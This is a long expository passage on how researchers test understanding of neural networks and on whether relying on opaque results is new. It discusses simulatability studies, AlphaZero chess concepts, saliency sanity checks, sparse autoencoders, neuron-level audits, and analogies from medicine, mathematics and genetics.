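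Using a language model to make the predictions is cheaper than recruiting people, but according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, "LLM simulators can bypass explanations". For instance, a language model that knows the capital of France can predict, without using the explanation, that another model will answer "Paris" when asked for it. High scores on such a test therefore do not show that the explanation would help a person.

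#### Predicting a single unit

People can also try to predict when one unit inside a network will respond. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this for units from nine vision networks. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and others that barely did, then said which of two new images they thought would activate it more. The study collected over 130,000 answers.

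Units were no easier to predict in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from 2014, although vision networks had become much more accurate since then.

This test covers only what each unit responds to, so someone could pass it for every unit and still not know how the network combines the units. Tests run on the model alone can examine those combinations, but they do not measure what a person understands.

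### Teaching chess grandmasters

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting networks did not explain how the networks worked. She later decided to stop trying to describe whole networks and instead pass on at least part of their knowledge to people, according to 72news.ru, a Russian news site summarising an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Kim and her colleagues, including Schut, tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

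AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search program that explores possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that the network contains many concepts familiar to human players, although it was not trained on human games. Schut's team looked for concepts that people did not already have.

#### Extracting and filtering the concepts

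The team defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and looked for it in several steps:

1. It selected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. For each position, the search had produced a preferred line of play and several worse ones. A program looked for a set of weights on the neurons of one layer that gave a higher weighted sum at every step of the preferred line than in the worse lines. It favoured sets in which most weights were zero.
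3. The team found other positions that fitted the same concept and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in them. It kept concepts that this student could learn and apply to positions it had not trained on.
4. It kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. After the first move of the preferred line their outputs are 2, 1 and 5, and after the first move of the alternative they are 1, 1 and 5. One move later, the outputs are 3, 1 and 4 in the preferred line and 1, 2 and 4 in the alternative. A weight of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the others scores the preferred line higher both times, 2 to 1 and then 3 to 1, so it qualifies as a concept. The layers the team studied have 16,384 neurons, and the weights don't show what the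 concept means in chess.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 out of every 1,000 would pass both.

As a control in the third step, the team trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This copy improved much less than the one trained on the concept, so the concepts contain something specific that another network, at least, can learn.

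The evidence that AlphaZero's chess concepts are new to people is weaker. In one layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns of activity and human games 7,857. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. But the network was trained on AlphaZero's own games, which may be why it represents them in more varied ways. Players could also know a pattern but use it so seldom that it is missing from a sample of human games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any new chess concept may closely resemble known ones, and that novelty is hard to judge without a description in words.

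#### The test

The four participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The team chose players of this level because they might be able to learn ideas just beyond what they could find alone. Educational psychologists call this range the zone of proximal development.

The players first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, but without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

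| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would make the result highly significant. But that standard error seems too small. If it was calculated across concepts in the usual way, it must be at least about 0.32, given these counts and a net gain of 11 whole puzzles. The improvement may still be significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

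There was also no control group of players who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The puzzles were divided between the sets at random, with only four per concept, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept. A future study could test the objection by giving some players random AlphaZero positions, as the team did with the student network.

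#### What did the players learn?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, and in one continuation this let AlphaZero give up its queen and still come out ahead.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever after seeing the calculations and gave two reasons why it was good to provoke the pawn. Neither was the queen sacrifice, which the researchers considered the new element. The same player's score on this concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. The player had clearly learned something, but perhaps not the idea the researchers had in mind.

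The researchers had trouble describing the concepts too. They summarise one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of the Huckins excerpt, also says it is hard to evaluate how completely the players understood the concepts.

Kim doubts that the method will transfer easily to science. According to 72news.ru, she acknowledges that science has no obvious counterpart to chess puzzles, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with solving problems if they couldn't explain the method to colleagues. She sees no guarantee that researchers will benefit from complex scientific networks in this way, but considers the work urgent.

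The retina training came close to being a scientific counterpart to the chess study, because the answers were known and Delavari's team could name the features it taught. If researchers want to teach biologists what AlphaGenome has learned about an unmeasured variant, they won't know the right answer until someone does the experiment. They could use the network's predictions as the answers, as the chess study did, but they might then teach biologists the network's mistakes.

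### Where the tests disagree

Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output. LIME and the composite explanations got the highest ratings for both film reviews and income records. But of the two, only LIME clearly improved the students' predictions, and only for income records.

The ratings were no better as a guide to individual answers. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income records. As Hase and Bansal point out, these results do not rule out a relationship, but researchers cannot assume an explanation works because people like it. The ratings measure how convincing people find an explanation, not how confident they are in their own predictions. Still, a doctor convinced by an explanation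 could easily trust a model too much.

In the 2023 version of the chess study, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then played a different one. The researchers suspect that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the players had learned.

A player can also find the correct move without fully understanding it. Before any teaching, one player found AlphaZero's pawn move in a puzzle and understood the general plan, but missed an important later queen move. After the teaching, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on that concept. The first answer counted as correct and the second as wrong, and the researchers concluded that the player had not learned the concept.

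Skill can also improve over many years without full understanding. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* says that top grandmasters are stronger than any previous generation because they study engines, even though they often cannot fully understand the engines' moves. A player can remember that a move works in certain positions without knowing why. To test whether players know the reason, researchers could change the position so that the reason no longer holds and ask whether the move is still good. In the bishop puzzle, for example, they could ask whether the queen sacrifice would still work if the pawn had not moved. AlphaZero's calculations show that the sacrifice would then lose.

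## How much of a network's computation can be accounted for?

People's scores on tests of understanding depend on who takes them, so researchers also test the network itself. For example, they may delete the pixels that a saliency map highlights, or replace part of the network with a simpler copy. Many of the results are percentages, but each measures something narrower than the share of the network that someone understands.

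### Deleting what a map highlights

Researchers often test whether an attribution is faithful by deleting the highlighted parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "dog". Blanking out the most highlighted tenth of the pixels lowers the score to 0.30, while blanking out a random tenth lowers it only to 0.80. The highlighted pixels therefore appear to matter more to the score than most others.

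But a photograph with a blacked-out patch is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the patch itself. Deleting random pixels does not fully control for this, because it leaves scattered specks instead of one large gap. A small drop is ambiguous too. Gichoya's networks, for example, could still predict race after the team covered the highlighted areas of chest X-rays. The maps may have missed areas that the networks used, or other areas may have held the same information.

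The result also depends on what replaces the deleted part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, showed this with neurons instead of pixels. A small language model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the lead stayed the same, because their output was nearly constant across questions. Zeroing them had removed a steady signal that the model needs, and there was no sign that it had removed knowledge about any particular capital.

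*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) cites work that tested scores researchers use to rate faithfulness and found them unreliable.

### Scrambling the network

A faithful saliency map should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was no real connection between image and label to learn. Some saliency methods still produced much the same maps.

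*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Given an image of a handwritten zero, many methods produced sensible-looking maps from a network that was trained on random labels and could classify digits no better than chance.

Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to edge detection, which traces outlines without a network or training data. An outline of a dog looks like a good explanation of the answer "dog", because people recognise dogs by their outlines. Maps of retinal photographs could mislead in the same way. The strongest edges in these photographs include the vessels and the rim of the optic disc, which the saliency maps for sex highlighted, so an ophthalmologist could not tell by looking whether a map showed what the network had used or only traced edges. Delavari's team could check, because it had trained a copy of its network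 on shuffled labels. If that copy's maps had also highlighted the disc and the vessels, the original maps would have been poor evidence about sex. The BagNet's patch scores avoid this problem because the network calculates its answer from them.

A method that passes both checks is sensitive to the weights and the data, but it may still highlight the wrong pixels. A method that fails the original checks can also pass a later version that uses images with several objects, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* reports for guided backpropagation.

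### What the scores cannot guarantee

Better attribution methods would not solve every problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that if models can be complicated enough, scores from any complete and linear method cannot guarantee anything about how the output responds to a small change in a feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a neutral input. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. Many common methods have both properties, including the integrated gradients that the Stanford team used on brain scans.

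Two invented models that predict risk from age alone show why. In the first, risk rises by 1 point per decade. In the second, it rises by 2 points per decade until age 40, then falls by 1 point per decade. Both give a sixty-year-old 6 points more than a newborn, so any complete method must give age a score of 6 in both. But ten more years would raise the risk in the first model and lower it in the second, so someone who had only the score could not tell which way the risk would move.

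The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee for every possible model, so the scores for a particular network may still be informative. A simple remedy is to change the feature slightly and run the network again, as geneticists do when they mutate DNA by computer.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that Bilodeau's proof needs complicated models, and proves that scores for single features also fail on very simple models with just one group of correlated features. Single-feature scores have a similar problem with the enhancer containing motifs A and B, since more than half of its activity came from the combination. The paper proposes scoring groups of features together.

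When two features carry nearly the same information, as the numbers of vessel nodes and vessel branches do, two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each network and stable from one network to the next. A laboratory that retrains its network may therefore get a new list of important features, even though the old list was faithful to the old network.

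### Copying the network with a simpler model

A surrogate model's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the network it imitates, for example the share of patients they both classify the same way, as sick or healthy. This differs from accuracy. If a network and its surrogate are each right about 90% of patients but are wrong about different patients, they agree on only 80%.

A surrogate can also have high fidelity and be nearly worthless as an explanation. If a network classes 950 of 1,000 patients as healthy, a surrogate that labels everyone healthy has a fidelity of 95%, yet it explains none of the 50 cases that doctors care about. Researchers need to compare the surrogate with a trivial rule like this one and report its fidelity for the rarer answer separately. They also need to say which inputs they used, because fidelity can vary between cases. LIME, for example, fits its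 linear formula around one case at a time, so the formula may match the network well for one patient and badly for the next.

Even with perfect fidelity, a surrogate need not work the way the network does, as the clinic's one-line rule showed.

### A neuron for cats and cars

To learn how a network works, researchers have to describe its parts, and the obvious part to start with is the neuron. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an ideal case in which a neuron has a large output at the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere. Changing that output would shift the model's answers towards or away from blue things.

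Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, the 2014 vision network also known as GoogLeNet.

The leading explanation was superposition. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses, polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is a hypothesis about how networks store features. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, and has to represent three features:

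| Feature in the image | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Car | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Dog | −1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to cats and cars. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cats by calculating

0.8 × neuron 1 + 0.6 × neuron 2

which gives 1 for a cat, 0.28 for a car and −0.8 for a dog. A threshold of 0.5 picks out the cat. If the image contains a cat and a dog, the outputs of the two neurons add up to −0.2 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.2, and the network misses the cat. The arrangement therefore works only if features that interfere with each other seldom appear together. If large networks store most features this way, nobody can read them one neuron at a time.

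### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find these combinations. It takes the outputs of one layer, say 500 numbers, turns them into thousands of feature scores, and rebuilds the 500 numbers from those scores. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active features, so only a few are active at once. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

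In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model in this way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers of the cat-and-car network, splitting some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and finding curve detectors that had not been apparent from single neurons.

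To measure how much an autoencoder misses, researchers put its rebuilt numbers into the network in place of the real ones and see how much worse the network becomes. The share of performance preserved is

(loss with the part removed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0. The loss rises to 10.0 when researchers remove one layer's output, but only to 3.2 when they replace that output with the reconstruction. The reconstruction prevents 6.8 of the 7.0-point increase, so the share is 6.8/7.0, or 97%. The DREAM study's figure of 15% for race in chest X-rays has the same form, with AUC in place of loss.

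The 97% is less impressive than it sounds. Removing a layer can damage a model so badly that even a rough reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the researchers had instead replaced the layer's output with its average, and the loss had risen only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would score 90%. The remaining gap of 0.2 may also be important. If the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word, an increase of 0.2 typically lowers p by about 18%. Developers may have to spend far more on training to reduce the loss from 3.2 to 3.0 than to reach 3.2, so the missing 3% could include much of what makes a large model better than a small one.

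An average also hides damage to rare skills. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on specialised knowledge, and the reconstruction destroys that knowledge, raising the loss on those words from 1 to 8. The average loss rises by only 0.007 and the share falls by a tenth of a percentage point, even though that knowledge may be exactly what a scientist cares about.

The formula also does not measure whether anyone can interpret the features. A program that copied the layer's output unchanged would score 100% without explaining anything. A list of the features active in a layer does not show how the earlier layers computed them.

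Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary by Chris Potts of Stanford University, describes training them as more art than science. It also notes that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for methods that detect and control concepts in language models. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, who led the *Zoom In* work, has suggested that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

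### "Already clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron, announced that he and his colleagues had misread it. He now works at Goodfire, the company that produced the explanations of genetic variants. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car have in common. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its output in the opposite direction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

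Cammarata believes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames design faults that overloaded the network's later layers, and weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were. When he trained the network with ordinary design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, but did not mix unrelated things. These ratings fit poorly with the experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which people found the units of newer vision networks no easier to predict than those of GoogLeNet. The studies used different networks and standards, so both results could be right.

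He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gains new triggers during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

#### The figure of 90%

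Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights. He counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative outputs separately and calls them its poles. By his estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact number, which depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it and on how broadly "one thing" is defined. For instance, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

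An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. Part of the difference comes from the model, since the 2023 project examined GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Cammarata has since returned to that model and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sample's margin of error is about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.7%. Better tools probably explain some of it, and a more generous standard may explain the rest.

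#### Is the standard too generous?

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The article also reports that Potts called the Goodfire essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, as IBTimes UK reports.

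Nanda's objection is serious because almost any set of images has something in common if the description is vague enough. Researchers can tell a discovery from a convenient label by testing whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new images. The V-shape account has some support of this kind, since the neuron reportedly does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Researchers could test it further with plain drawings of a V and photographs of unusually round-faced cats.

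Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did test predictions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion that Goodfire published in November with Cammarata as a co-author. The team used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because even a vague description such as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random text. A harder test would compare them with passages about other ships.

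In a stricter test, the judge had to estimate the neuron's output at each word. Replacing the real outputs with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. That result applies to strong activations, which seem to matter most, since removing the weakest 92.2% of activations increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. But the weak activations are the hardest to describe, and the examples of rare skills show why loss may rise sharply in particular cases even when the average increase is small. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

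*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, provides some independent support for studying neurons directly. It found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. This weakens the case for training a second network first, but it does not confirm the 90% figure.

### From single neurons to a computation

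Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, researchers would still need to know how the neurons work together. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers could not guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning might do something else in combination with another.

Goodfire tested a group of 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* in Qwen3-32B. The model originally answered a riddle about the film with "Scar". After Goodfire removed the group, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons left that probability at 0.91. Yavuz points out that this shows the group matters but not how much of the group the answer requires.

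Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models answered questions that take two steps. To name the villain of *The Lion King*, for example, a model first has to identify the hero, Simba. Yavuz recorded the neurons' outputs when the model answered only the first step, then copied them into its run on the full question. This usually made the model prefer the first-step answer. For the *Lion King* question, copying the outputs of 4 of the 12 neurons was enough to cause this in one model, while the other two needed 7 and 8.

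In one model, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference in 3 of the 10 questions where the whole group worked. The same was true in 7 of 10 questions in another model and 7 of 8 in the third. A researcher who found either subset might mistake it for the mechanism. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute its result.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a search of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that support a common behaviour, without choosing the behaviours in advance. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency in at least one layer. These cases include grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On the other 89.7%, the behaviour may depend on larger groups or on groups that the search missed.

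#### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to divide up the weights instead of the neurons' outputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026), which Goodfire published in May, did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The weights between two sets of neurons form a table, or matrix. The method, called parameter decomposition, splits each matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. It looks for a split in which only a few pieces matter for any one input.

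Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and produces one pattern in its output. The model's largest such matrices have 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million, while a piece of one needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. The team allowed for 38,912 pieces across 24 matrices, and about 10,000 had a measurable effect.

This gets closer to the computation than a sparse autoencoder does, because the pieces are parts of the weights that perform it. But researchers still have to work out what 10,000 pieces do and how they interact, and Qwen3-32B has more than 400 times as many weights as this model. Judging from the model's dimensions, the 24 matrices also contain only about 28 million of its weights. Most of the others belong to the table that turns words into numbers.

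*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) reviews the field that studies networks' internal mechanisms. It concludes that the field must solve many problems, including conceptual ones, before it can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. Results published since then may make some of those problems easier, but they do not yet fully account for any large model.

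### Is there a scale of opacity?

There is no agreed scale for how much of a network's computation can be accounted for. Beisbart's definition allows one method to be more opaque than another but provides no unit for the difference. Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Hilton is estimating how much of the inner workings researchers understand, while Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function someone can describe.

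A usable scale would need a unit (such as neurons, weights or behaviours), an agreed standard for when a unit has been explained, and a zero point. AUC has a zero point because guessing gives 0.5 on any task. The zero point for the share of performance preserved depends on how researchers remove the layer, so two laboratories can get different percentages from the same network and autoencoder.

A single figure for how much of a network's computation can be accounted for might not help scientists much. A geneticist who wants to know why AlphaGenome responds to the ETS-like motif near *TAL1* needs to trace one prediction through the network. Even if 97% of the network's computation were accounted for, the explanation for that prediction could be in the remaining 3%.

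## Is it new for experts to rely on results they cannot explain?

A geneticist can use AlphaGenome's prediction about *TAL1* without knowing how the network computed it, if there are other reasons to trust it. Doctors, mathematicians and engineers relied on results they could not explain long before anyone trained a large network. Five well-known cases each involved a different kind of missing explanation and different reasons for relying on the result.

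### Drugs with an unknown mechanism

Chemists at Bayer made pure aspirin in 1897. Doctors prescribed it for more than 70 years before John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. In 1995, other researchers worked out how aspirin blocks the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, but nobody yet knows exactly why it steadies mood. People have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, and Asimov Press notes that its mechanism is still not fully understood.

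Nobody could explain how these drugs worked, not even the companies that sold them. Doctors first relied on their experience with patients, and later on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. If the treated group does better by more than luck would explain, the drug caused the improvement, even if nobody knows how.

A network's score on held-out examples is weaker evidence, because it shows only that certain features and outcomes occur together in the data. If a drug had raised the blood marker in the clinic example, the network would still score well, but a trial of a treatment that lowered the marker would find no benefit. Hospitals can also test a network in a randomised trial, where chance decides which patients' doctors see its predictions. This would show whether using the network helps patients, but not why its features are associated with the disease.

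### Skills that people cannot put into words

Professional chick sexers often cannot say how they tell male chicks from female ones. Hatcheries can still rely on them because any mistakes become obvious as the chicks grow up. Biederman and Shiffrar turned the skill into a short lesson, which showed that it could be explained even though the experts had never put it into words.

Radiologists have a similar skill that is harder to explain. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016), Evans, Haygood and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each. The radiologists could tell normal mammograms from abnormal ones with an effect size of about 1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, but they could not say where the abnormality was. They also did better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in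 the other one. Fine detail was more informative than broad shapes, and differences in breast density did not seem to explain the radiologists' performance.

The signal in the mammograms is much like the race signal in chest X-rays, which networks could also find in many parts of the image. Neither the radiologists nor the researchers know what the mammogram signal is. The evidence that it exists comes from the patients' later diagnoses. Nobody treats a patient on the basis of a half-second glimpse, and radiologists go on to look for a lesion they can point to.

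### A proof too long to read

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, provided each country is in one piece. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their argument supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them:

1. Every such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries.
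2. If a map contains one of these arrangements, a smaller map must also need five colours.
3. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist.

The computer worked for more than 1,000 hours, mostly on the second step, and no mathematician could have checked all of its work by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians normally accept a proof because they can survey it, or follow it from beginning to end, and nobody had surveyed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who accept results because a genius called Simon vouches for them. He argued that accepting a theorem because a computer has checked it is also an appeal to authority, so it depends on evidence that the authority is reliable. Tymoczko concluded that the proof had brought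 a kind of experiment into mathematics. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and that an argument can be a proof even if nobody manages to survey it.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) treats opacity as an inability to check the steps of a justification, mainly because of its length and the time required. The proof of the four-color theorem fits this description well, because each step is simple but there are too many to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that the program Coq could check. Mathematicians then had to trust only Coq's small central part, which people can read, instead of Appel and Haken's program.

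No such check exists for the network that predicts a patient's sex from an image of the retina. Someone could verify every multiplication and confirm that the network's output was "male", but that would not show that the patient is a man.

### A circuit that no engineer designed

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The software tried many arrangements of a chip's components, kept and varied the best ones, and repeated this thousands of times. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the final circuit worked almost perfectly with fewer components than an engineer would have used. Several components were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them.

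At first, Thompson could not explain the circuit. After several experiments, he concluded that the isolated components influenced their neighbours through small changes in the electrical field. The circuit failed when he copied it to other components or when the room temperature changed.

Of the five cases, Thompson's circuit is the closest to a trained network, because a search for good performance produced a mechanism that nobody had chosen. His tests justified relying on the circuit only under the conditions in which he ran them. The circuit had the same weakness as a shortcut, since it depended on something that happened to be true of one set of components. But a trained network, unlike the circuit, can be copied to another computer and will give practically the same answers there.

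### Sums of thousands of genetic effects

A polygenic score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, most of which have tiny effects:

score = sum over variants of (effect of one copy × number of copies the person has)

Suppose three genetic variants change height by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 cm per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a total score of 0.7 cm. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) identified 12,111 such variants in data from 5.4 million people. The variants accounted for about 40% of the differences in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10–20% in other groups.

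Anyone can read this formula, so the score is not opaque in the way a neural network is, but geneticists usually cannot say why a variant goes with the trait. Many of the variants lie in regulatory DNA, and some merely sit close to the one that affects the trait. Others may reflect a person's surroundings, since parents provide a home as well as pass on variants. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, found that the link between people's scores and their education was only about half as strong after accounting for their parents' scores.

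Geneticists rely on a polygenic score because it predicts the trait in people whose data they did not use to build it. The same kind of evidence supports most neural networks, and it has the same limits. For example, a polygenic score is less accurate in ancestry groups other than the one it was built from.

### The case for continuity

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on results it cannot explain. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors know far fewer, so their theories are often less certain than the results of their trials. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because their theory of cancer predicted that this would lead to fewer recurrences. Trials proved the theory wrong. In another trial, researchers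 expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took it with vitamin A developed more cancer.

London concludes that hospitals should judge a network by its accuracy compared with the alternatives, and use it only for tasks it has been tested on. He points out that a doctor's own judgement is also opaque, and harder to audit than a computer program.

A case from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center tests this argument. Researchers there wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but Nautilus reports that a simpler model with readable rules had one that would have sent patients with asthma home. These patients had done well in the past because the hospital always sent them to intensive care. Rich Caruana and his colleagues reasoned that the networks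 had surely learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it.

London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. This is true, but a test on the hospital's own records would not have exposed the mistake, since those patients had survived. A trial might have exposed it, but only by putting people with asthma in danger. The readable rule let doctors find the problem without a trial, so explanations can be valuable even to someone who thinks only tests can justify using a model.

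#### Reliable processes

Durán defends reliance on opaque methods in more general terms. In Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. Nobody has to see inside it. He calls this view computational reliabilism and lists three kinds of evidence for reliability:

- the technical performance of the algorithm;
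- its place in scientific practice, including the theories it draws on and the judgement of experts;
- its acceptance by a scientific community that is able to reject it.

He compares this with a microscope, which scientists trust because of the laws of optics, the skill of trained observers and the colleagues who check what they see.

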